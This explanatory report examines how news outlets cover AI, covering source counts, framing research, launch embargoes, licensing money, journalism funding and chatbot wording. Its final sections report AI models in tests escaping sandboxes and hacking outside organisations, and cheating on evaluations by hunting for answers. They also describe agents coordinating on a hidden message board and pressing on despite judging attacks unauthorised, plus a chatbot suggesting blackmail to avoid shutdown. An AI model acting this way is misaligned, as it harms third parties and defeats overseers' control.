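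The wording of articles provides more direct evidence of influence. Grandiose claims about AI were rare and usually took up only a sentence or two, linked to someone from industry with a stake in the product. Articles that cited only sources with a stake were almost four times as likely to predict a better future as articles that cited only sources without one. The *Journal* was the most favourable of the three newspapers but used no more hype than the others, and some of its articles were mainly about how exaggerated claims for AI had become.

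Whether these articles stressed AI's benefits or its costs is only a rough measure of how they covered safety. The most common cost, mentioned in 53 percent of them, was that AI did not work very well. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 percent, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A columnist who calls chatbots clunky and one who fears they will take over the world both stress costs, though they disagree about how capable AI is.

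### Quoted sources after ChatGPT

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a much stronger industry presence in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noted that the newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert".

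The 67 percent is hard to compare with other figures because Barakat does not state how many articles or people it covers. The sample also included stories only loosely connected to AI, such as one about a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate. Articles about technology companies in general are likely to quote more people from technology companies.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, used software to sort 3,560 articles that 13 popular Brazilian outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. About two-thirds were about the economy or products, and the largest topics were work and product news. Company names were prominent, but the software counted every name in the text, so criticism of Google added to Google's total just as an interview with its chief executive did.

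The most common four-word phrase in the Brazilian articles was "The New York Times", which appeared 119 times. Some of those articles were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but others came from its licensing service or described its reporting, so an American reporter's choice of sources can reach readers in Brazil.

Counts of who is quoted in German newspapers contradict the idea that industry dominates. For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles about text-generating AI, published by ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out people's names, and a researcher then checked who was quoted and recorded their backgrounds. The team found 1,247 people quoted about the technology in 689 of the articles, counting each person once per article.

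Businesses supplied 375 of them (30.07 percent) and science 372 (29.83 percent). Politics followed with 12 percent, while education and culture had about 6 percent each. Even Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made up only about 5 percent of the total between them, with 33 and 32 appearances. Industry's share is close to the 33 percent in the British factsheet. The main difference is that scientists made up almost 30 percent in Germany, while academics made up 17 percent in Britain, though the two teams counted slightly differently.

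The equality between business and science is less reassuring given what these people knew. Lüders and colleagues distinguished several types of expertise. People with performative expertise can build AI systems but not necessarily explain how they work. People with epistemic expertise have the theoretical knowledge to explain a system, investigate its limits and justify the conclusions. People with moral expertise have studied the technology enough to judge its ethical and social consequences, but don't build it or research how it works.

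About 730 of the 1,247 people quoted had some relevant expertise. Performative experts were the largest group, with 301 appearances, and about four-fifths of them came from AI or software companies. Moral experts appeared 182 times. Epistemic experts, nearly all of them scientists, appeared only 150 times, so at most 12 percent of the people quoted offered independent knowledge of how the systems work.

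Many of the other scientists spoke about consequences. Scientists made up about half of the moral experts, a group that also included the novelist John Grisham. The businesspeople were just as mixed, and from July to September 2023 slightly more than half of them appeared as users of the technology or as people affected by it. A manager who used ChatGPT to write advertisements counted towards the same 30 percent as Altman. On whether a model is safe to release, it is more useful to compare the 241 experts from AI and software companies with the 147 scientists who could explain the technology, a ratio of about five to three.

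The mix of speakers also changed over time. Early articles relied mostly on users and people affected by chatbots. In April 2023, performative experts rose to 35 percent and moral experts to 18 percent, while users and affected people fell to 15 percent. Lüders and colleagues suggest this shift was connected to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The timing fits, but moral experts became prominent again that summer with no obvious event to explain it.

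These figures for expertise are tentative. One person did the main coding, and a second coder's decisions on expertise matched that person's less closely than researchers normally require for firm conclusions. The counts of businesspeople and scientists are more reliable because they do not depend on those difficult judgements.

### Who gets the blame and who should act

Sources can also influence what a story presents as a problem's cause and remedy, two of the functions in Entman's definition of framing. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined whom *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* held responsible for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI. The newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals. They also discussed AI's social and economic effects more than its cultural or political ones.

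Writers who blame society may call for new laws or institutions, while those who blame individuals may only call for people to use chatbots more carefully. But the distinction is too broad to show the newspapers' views on the safety gap. A company that skips a test and a legislature that does not require one both count as institutions, and readers who want something done need to know which of them to press.

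The people who could pass such laws have rarely appeared in these stories. Politicians and officials featured in only 35 of the 208 American articles from before ChatGPT and made up 12 percent of the people quoted in Germany. Lüders and colleagues found this share surprisingly low compared with coverage of climate change and Covid-19. They suggest that fascination with a new technology may still have been driving the debate, or that politicians were unsure who should regulate something so international.

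### Safety researchers who work for AI companies

Suppose a safety researcher at Orrin Labs, the invented maker of the Tansy chatbot, tells a newspaper that eight weeks was too short for outside testers to examine the model. In the British count she would be an industry source. Vicsek and colleagues would call her an invested source, and the article would probably have a cost frame. If she resigned and repeated the criticism the next day, her knowledge of the tests would be the same, but she would now be a former employee, a group that appeared mostly in critical articles.

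The German categories would also fit her poorly. Lüders and colleagues usually inferred the expertise of people at AI companies from their employer, so she would count as a developer even if her job was to study how models fail. If she only revealed inside information, she would not count as an expert at all. The researchers excluded such whistleblowers because outsiders usually do not know that the information exists and so cannot ask for it. This definition is sensible, but it leaves out some of the people who know most about how a company tests its models.

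It is reasonable to treat company safety researchers as invested, because the company pays their salaries and they may own shares in it or need its permission to speak. Their warnings can also help sell the product, because a system that might threaten humanity sounds powerful. Vicsek and colleagues recommend that future studies look at "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe. Studies that classify coverage by benefits and costs would count such a warning only as a cost.

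Safety researchers also have first-hand knowledge that few outsiders have, and some do speak against their employers' interests, as company researchers did during the extinction warnings of September 2026. A general warning that AI may one day be dangerous probably does an employer little harm, but a statement that the company released a particular model before finishing its tests could drive away customers or bring in a regulator. A researcher who makes such a statement is not promoting the product, though she could still be mistaken or have a grievance.

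A better count would therefore record a source's employer, what the source knows first-hand, and whether the statement helps or harms the employer. It would also change the usual advice to quote a wider range of people. Vicsek and colleagues recommend quoting more people from civil society, government and critical scholarship, who could raise questions that a company would rather avoid. But most of them would not know how long the testers had with Tansy. A newspaper could publish very critical stories on that subject based entirely on employees' complaints, and all of its sources would still be counted as industry.

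## Launch schedules, access and money in AI journalism

A company that launches an AI model chooses the day, prepares the documents and decides which employees may speak. Reporters then have a few hours, or at best a few days, to write an article. Journalists and media researchers blame this routine for much of what is wrong with AI news, especially the lack of reporting on what happens after a launch. Coverage also faces financial pressures, because publishers both sell their articles to AI companies and sue them, and foundations worried about AI pay some reporters' salaries.

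### From announcement to follow-up

Suppose Orrin Labs, the invented maker of Tansy, emails six reporters on the Thursday before the launch and offers them an early look. The condition is an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, here 10 a.m. on Monday. Each reporter gets a weekend with the chatbot, an interview with the head of product and a table of scores comparing Tansy with its rivals. None of them gets the system card, because Orrin Labs has not finished it. The embargo helps readers because a reporter can check more in a weekend than in an hour. But Orrin Labs decides who receives the offer and what it includes, and a reporter who declines will publish later than those who accept.

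The six articles appear on Monday at 10 a.m. Newsrooms without early access write their own versions from the company's announcement. By the afternoon, an investor, a rival executive and a well-known critic have commented on social media, and their comments lead to a second round of articles. Another company launches something on Wednesday. Three weeks later, Orrin Labs publishes the system card, which contains the first solid information about Tansy's safety, but few editors still want a story about Tansy.

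In *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, published by the US news outlet Straight Arrow in July 2026, Marisa Porto, a professor of local news at the University of North Carolina, said, "What is missing is follow-up reporting." She wanted reporters to find out whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and what the trade-offs were. Those questions take longer to answer, and even a day's delay can hurt a story's chances. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, said journalists flock to a subject because it fills their social media feeds and so seems to be what everyone is discussing. Felix Simon, who studies news and AI, thought reporters tended to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, concentrated on big releases and underestimated the effects of AI already in use.

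These are the opinions of three people, and Straight Arrow did not count how often follow-up stories appear. But the opinions fit CARMA's finding that favourable coverage rises sharply around launches and falls between them.

The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, interviewed academics and reporters for Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that coverage tended to be "led by what the companies say" the technology will do. Simon described a hype cycle that starts with large promises. Coverage then splits into predictions of utopia and catastrophe, and becomes more measured after a few months. If companies release new models every few weeks, the measured stage for one model will coincide with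 the excitement about the next.

ChatGPT was an exception to the usual schedule. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and anyone could test it in December, but the Tow Center's data show that online coverage picked up significantly only in January and February 2023. By then BuzzFeed had said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a competitor, Bard. The timing suggests that other companies' announcements did more than the release to make ChatGPT a major story, which may be one reason reporters so often describe AI as a race. Business channels also covered chatbots more than cable news channels did, and CNBC covered them most.

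Paris Martineau, then a reporter at *The Information*, told the Tow Center that the cause was "systemic". Advertising revenue had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and editors needed articles that would attract readers from search engines. Porto made a similar argument three years later and pointed out that companies such as Google and Meta influence which stories people see online. Both companies also develop AI, so newspapers report on the products of companies they partly depend on for readers.

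Some newsrooms go back and check the industry's claims about AI. According to Online News Association's *Hype Correction*, an account of an award finalist, *MIT Technology Review* published a package of articles re-examining the claims of an industry it described as in "full-on hype mode". One reporter investigated how programmers used AI tools and whether the tools made them more productive. Another examined the claim that AI would replace lawyers because a chatbot could pass the bar exam. Both articles were about usefulness, but a reporter could cover safety in a similar way by returning to a model six months after its release and checking whether problems that testers had found or missed had harmed anyone.

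As a remedy, Warzel suggests that journalists write about what AI can do now instead of hypothetical futures. This advice would rule out many stories about extinction but not stories about rushed testing, because the number of weeks testers had with a model is already a fact on launch day.

### What reporters cannot check alone

Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot and report the answers. It is much harder to find out whether the chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. That takes specialists, a comparison with what the novice could learn from a search engine, and preferably a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Few newsrooms could do this, and even professional outside testers rely on developers for access. An article about safety testing published on launch day will therefore mostly repeat the developer's results.

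Companies can also grant or refuse interviews with executives. *MIT Technology Review* promoted one article in its package, an explanation of what an AI bubble might look like, by mentioning the freelance author's "unique access to tech leaders" such as Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. A possible bubble is an unflattering subject, so access does not always produce friendly coverage. But a reporter who makes a living from such interviews could lose them by writing a harsh story.

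Former employees can speak without the company's permission unless they have signed an agreement not to. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements prevented staff from airing safety concerns, according to Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*. Such agreements would affect reporting on whether safety research keeps pace with launches more than reporting on most other subjects, because a reporter can judge a chatbot's writing without help but needs someone from inside the company to learn that managers shortened the tests.

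### Licensing deals

Since 2023, AI companies have paid publishers for the right to use their articles. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) counts 99 such deals by September 2026. At first AI companies mainly wanted articles to train their models, but now they more often want current articles that a chatbot can use to answer questions. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication, many deals also let the publisher build its own products with the AI company's technology. A newspaper can therefore be both a supplier and a customer of an AI company it reports on.

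The known sums vary widely. In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, reportedly got more than $250 million over five years, and later signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Together these deals could bring in about $25 million a quarter. In the most recent quarter, News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The AI money is thus only about 1 percent of revenue, but it matters more to profit because selling an article a second time costs very little.

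Other publishers have kept their prices secret. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic paid the Associated Press for election-night polling data, its first payment to a news publisher. Neither side disclosed the terms. The same month, Apple made agreements with more than 20 news organisations, also without giving figures, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Condé Nast, whose magazines include *Wired* and *The New Yorker*, signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

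Some newspapers mention these deals in their articles. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 story in The Philadelphia Inquirer about AI safety campaigners, quotes an OpenAI executive and then adds in brackets that *The Washington Post* "has a content partnership with OpenAI". The story apparently came from the *Post*. Readers learn from such a note that a tie exists, but not how much it is worth.

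Critics worry that newsrooms may come to rely on big technology companies. Simon told the Tow Center in 2023 that sensational stories were distracting people from more pressing questions, including this one. Publishers reply that AI companies will use their work anyway and should pay for it. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, hopes that more of these companies will choose "compensation over confiscation".

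AI companies also give newsrooms money without buying articles. According to ProPublica, which later joined the programme, OpenAI and Microsoft each put $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits into a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, when it began in October 2024. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026. The programme helps publishers use AI and does not pay for reporting about it. OpenAI has also bought the daily technology talk show TBPN, reportedly for the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026).

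### Lawsuits, and how to measure an effect

Lawsuits give publishers a financial interest in the opposite direction. By Press Gazette's count, claimants led by *The New York Times* have brought about a dozen cases against OpenAI since the end of 2023, and about six against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Nine regional US newspapers are seeking a total of more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on a licence. AI companies argue that the law permits their use of published text. Perplexity answered CNN by saying "You can't copyright facts", and OpenAI says its training is "grounded in fair use".

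Some arguments in these copyright cases resemble news stories about AI products being launched faster than safety research can keep up. Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag, accused OpenAI in its complaint of seeking to "move fast and break things". A publisher that makes this argument in court might benefit if the public came to see OpenAI as reckless.

Many publishers have deals with some AI companies and are suing others. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and has a licensing deal with Amazon. OpenAI pays News Corp, which is suing Perplexity. Condé Nast has deals with OpenAI, Amazon and Meta but joined a suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. It therefore makes little sense to divide publishers into those that AI companies have bought off and those that are fighting them.

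A publisher's deal with an AI company, or lawsuit against one, can create a conflict of interest but does not prove an effect on coverage. Earlier studies show how easy it would be to infer such an effect wrongly. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable of the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues examined, but the articles in their sample date from 2021 and 2022, before the newspaper's owner had a deal with OpenAI. *The New York Times* was already suing OpenAI when Barakat found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of its coverage worked in commercial technology.

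To measure an effect, a researcher could compare newspapers before and after a deal, and use newspapers without a deal to allow for other changes. In an invented example, the share of launch stories that mention safety testing falls from 30 to 24 percent at newspapers that sign with OpenAI, and from 28 to 25 percent at newspapers that do not. The estimated effect of signing is:

(24 − 30) − (25 − 28) = −3 percentage points

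If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, half of the fall at the signing newspapers would have happened anyway. That assumption could fail if publishers sign when they are already becoming more enthusiastic about AI. Amazon pays *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, so a researcher could also check whether the newspaper's treatment of the two companies diverged after the deal and the lawsuit.

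### The Tarbell fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays for reporters to cover AI. Its fellows take a three-month course and then work in a newsroom for nine months. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian*. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. In October 2026 the centre also announced at least $10 million in grants to newsrooms by the end of 2027. The first grants are $250,000 for an investigative team at NPR, the US public radio network, and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video show made with NPR. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists accountability reporting on frontier companies among the priorities.

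The centre's money comes largely from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records that it had received about $26 million by autumn 2026. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave 89 percent of it, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave 8 percent. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. The donors of almost all the centre's money have therefore had a financial link to a company its fellows cover.

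The arrangement became controversial over an NBC News story, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits mentioned in it, the Future of Life Institute, had donated to Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure. The institute's recorded donation is $150,000, less than 1 percent of what Tarbell had received by 2026. OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, but it complained about the funding, not the accuracy of the story.

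Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre and one between the centre and the newsrooms. These arrangements are close to normal practice in nonprofit news. The Institute for Nonprofit News, whose standards NOTUS follows, allows donors to support coverage of a particular topic as long as the newsroom controls what it publishes.

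In late 2025, the *Washington Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. Other subjects it listed included deepfakes, misinformation, biased models and the energy use of data centres. But counts by Allaham and colleagues show that these subjects are common in AI news generally. The *Examiner* did not compare the fellows with other reporters in the same newsrooms, so its review cannot show that the funding made any difference.

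Fellows and their editors decide what to write, and Crosson told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People at several host organisations confirmed that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Tani thinks editors should be more wary of such arrangements but credits the fellows with newsworthy stories, including some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher whom fellows have interviewed, wrote that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He is not a neutral source, since he was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

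The firewall addresses the accusation that donors dictate stories, but donors can affect the news without seeing drafts. Paying for an AI reporter makes more AI stories likely, which is closer to agenda-setting than to framing. Tarbell hopes for some influence of this kind. Its recruiting post, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, told candidates that journalists can hold AI companies accountable and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". The money is also hard to compare with licensing fees. News Corp may receive about twice as much from OpenAI in a year as Tarbell has received in its history, but licensing fees go to the publisher as a whole, while a fellowship pays directly for someone to write about AI.

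Other donors want different stories. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, gives AI reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate topics such as surveillance and government use of AI. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives".

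### Paid videos

Campaigners also pay online creators, who can reach millions of people without a newsroom. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The newspaper did not report the fees. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects by creators and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

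The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, requires them to devote 60 percent of their content during that time to AI's effects on society. They can choose which effects to cover, such as job losses rather than extinction. Tarbell, by contrast, leaves assignments to the newsroom. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, but the label covers only the sponsored video, not a creator's later unpaid videos on the same subject.

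David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, objects instead to the money on both sides, which she thinks has polarised the field and drawn attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The industry's side includes political action committees backed by Meta and OpenAI. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, replies that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that much of the public gets its information from creators. Hank Green, the *SciShow* host, said he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

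Creators have their own reasons to make AI sound frightening. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it at first. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views.

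## How the news describes chatbots and their misbehaviour

Reporters have to choose whether to write that a chatbot "generated" a false statement or "lied", and whether a model under test "reached" the internet or "escaped" to it. Researchers who have counted such wording find that the news often presents chatbots as acting but seldom as thinking. The choice mattered more between July and September 2026, when four companies confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Several headlines were wrong about how the models had got online, and the companies' own wording was sometimes unreliable too.

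### Acting and thinking

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 articles about AI published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They distinguished two kinds of wording that make AI sound human. Agentic wording, such as "ChatGPT wrote the essay", presents the system as doing something. The second kind, such as "ChatGPT knows the answer", also presents it as having a mind.

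Of the articles, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The researchers used software to find 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject, then coded them by hand using a dictionary of words that people apply to minds. Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 percent also described it as having a mind. These last articles made up 0.8 percent of all the articles about AI. The researchers found no wording that described a model as having emotions.

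The figure for agents sounds high, but English makes such wording hard to avoid. People say that a program crashed or a car refused to start without believing that either has a will. The method also misses some human-like wording, such as "The reporter argued with ChatGPT," because the chatbot is not the subject of the sentence.

Wording that implied that a model has a mind varied by outlet but not by region. It was more common than expected in *The New York Times*, *The Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, so newsroom habits may explain it better than national culture does. Some writers used it to repeat a company's claims or to explain a program quickly, but others used it to attack the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6 percent of the 2,188 sentences explicitly denied that the model could do or think something.

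In Singapore, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues coded 336 articles from three major news websites for *Exploring AI identity*. They asked whether the news presented AI that communicates with people as a tool or as a social actor, something that takes part in social life as a person does. The articles usually presented it as a tool and tended to focus on benefits and advances. After ChatGPT appeared, they gave more space to risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict.

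Headlines may use more human-like wording than articles do. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measured such wording by hiding the name of the technology in a sentence and having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". News headlines scored higher than the abstracts of research papers, even when the comparison included only papers that news articles had cited. The highest-scoring headlines typically used verbs such as "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool", while in the lowest-scoring ones people "develop", "build" or "use" the technology.

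### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Its 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*.

They used frame semantics, where a "frame" is not what Entman meant by the word but a typical situation with a set of roles. A warning, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. When artists warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the images are part of the topic. Software labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, so the researchers could look up which role AI filled. When AI is the topic of a warning, somebody is worried about it. When AI makes a statement or holds a belief, the sentence treats it like a person.

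Mentions of danger became more common. The share of articles with at least one frame from a list that included risk, crime and weapons rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the share of frames that were warnings roughly tripled. A sentence with a danger word near the term "AI" may describe AI catching criminals, so two people also read 400 such sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of danger. One judged that it was in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the rise came from specific abuses such as fraud, but mentions of unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

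The number of sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011 after the launch, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. Someone who read the news in general would still have seen such wording far more often, because there was so much more coverage of AI.

Part of the fall reflects a fad in 2022, when image generators were new and more than a fifth of the earlier sentences told readers what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Phrases such as "AI said", however, became more common once chatbots arrived. The two readers agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent of the human-like sentences. The reader trained in computer science often saw an ordinary technical term, such as "machine learning", where the social scientist saw a comparison with people.

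### The Bing chatbot

One of the best-known early stories of a misbehaving chatbot dates from February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for two hours. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot produced text about wanting to be free and alive, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript under a headline that quoted the words "I want to be alive".

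To judge such a story, readers need to know whether the behaviour arose in a test or in ordinary use, what instructions the system had, what harm followed and who discovered the behaviour. Some members of the public could already use the Bing chatbot, but Roose was deliberately probing its limits and told readers so. His questions invited talk of secret desires. The harm was slight, and users rather than Microsoft made the behaviour public. Most of this information was in the column and the transcript, but none of it was in the headline.

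A model trained on human writing, including a lot of fiction about machines that long for freedom, can produce "I want to be alive" without wanting anything. The headline could therefore mislead readers about the chatbot's inner life and still alert them to a faulty product. Microsoft's search tool had urged a customer to end their marriage, and within days the company limited conversations to five exchanges.

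In June 2022, *The Washington Post* reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The article said that the AI had been able to change Lemoine's mind about a law of robotics. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) objects to this wording because, although the weather can also change a person's mind, making an AI agent the subject of the sentence implies that the agent meant to do it.

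### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In 2026, reporters had to describe what models did as well as what they said. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computer without direct internet access. The models used a lot of computing power to look for a way to reach the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service that the sandbox needed for installing software, escaped through that flaw, and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

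The incident caused limited harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), the models took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network, but not its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the alarm to the intrusion on July 20, although in late May one of its teams had seen agents get onto the internet without permission.

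Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026), in *Fortune*, had the most complete headline. The full version also named the secure test environment, the victim and the motive, which was to cheat on an evaluation. Only "secretly" goes beyond OpenAI's announcement, which described no attempt at concealment. A day later, the same magazine ran Nolan's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whose headline did not mention the test. The German broadcaster DW attributed "went rogue" to the company in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), but "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, and DW quoted a statement in which Sam Altman called the incident "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

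Calmer headlines left out just as much. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions neither the test nor the breakout, and it refers to one model when more than one took part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) is the least accurate of the five. OpenAI had made mistakes in containing the models, but the models targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

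OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Unlike most of the journalists, OpenAI mentioned in its title that the incident happened during a test, but it left out the hacking, which all of them included.

In August, OpenAI revealed details that were not public when the July headlines were written. Agents working on separate tasks had built a hidden message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 percent were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI now called the conduct misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

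When this account came out on August 26, Fortune (2026) returned to the story and asked what OpenAI had left out. It noted that the outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had agreed to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warning signs in May.

### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into three organisations. All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which a model must break into a computer to find hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The instructions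 set no limits on where Claude could look.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found all of this itself, and the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

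PBS kept the most important qualification in its headline, which said that the models had hacked three organisations "during testing". ThePrint, an Indian news site, explained later in its article what Anthropic had told Claude about the simulation. *Fortune* used a more dramatic headline in Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). This misrepresented Anthropic's disclosure, which said that Claude had used an open path and had not deliberately tried to escape. The rest of the headline was better, because it told readers that two of the victims "didn't even notice". A week later, Fortune (2026) again wrote that Claude had exploited weaknesses in its test environments.

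In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that its instructions had led Claude to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company now thought its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

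A reporter who wrote in July that Claude had mistaken real companies for simulated ones accurately reflected the best document available, but that document was wrong, or at least too confident. The harm also looked worse in the second account, in which Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone who read only the July stories would have missed both corrections.

### Meta and Google

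On August 5, *The Information* reported Meta's case and Meta confirmed it. The company said that an error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another organisation's system. In Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), an NPR radio report, the reporter called the company's statement "very brief and vague". The statement did not name the victim or reveal the model's instructions.

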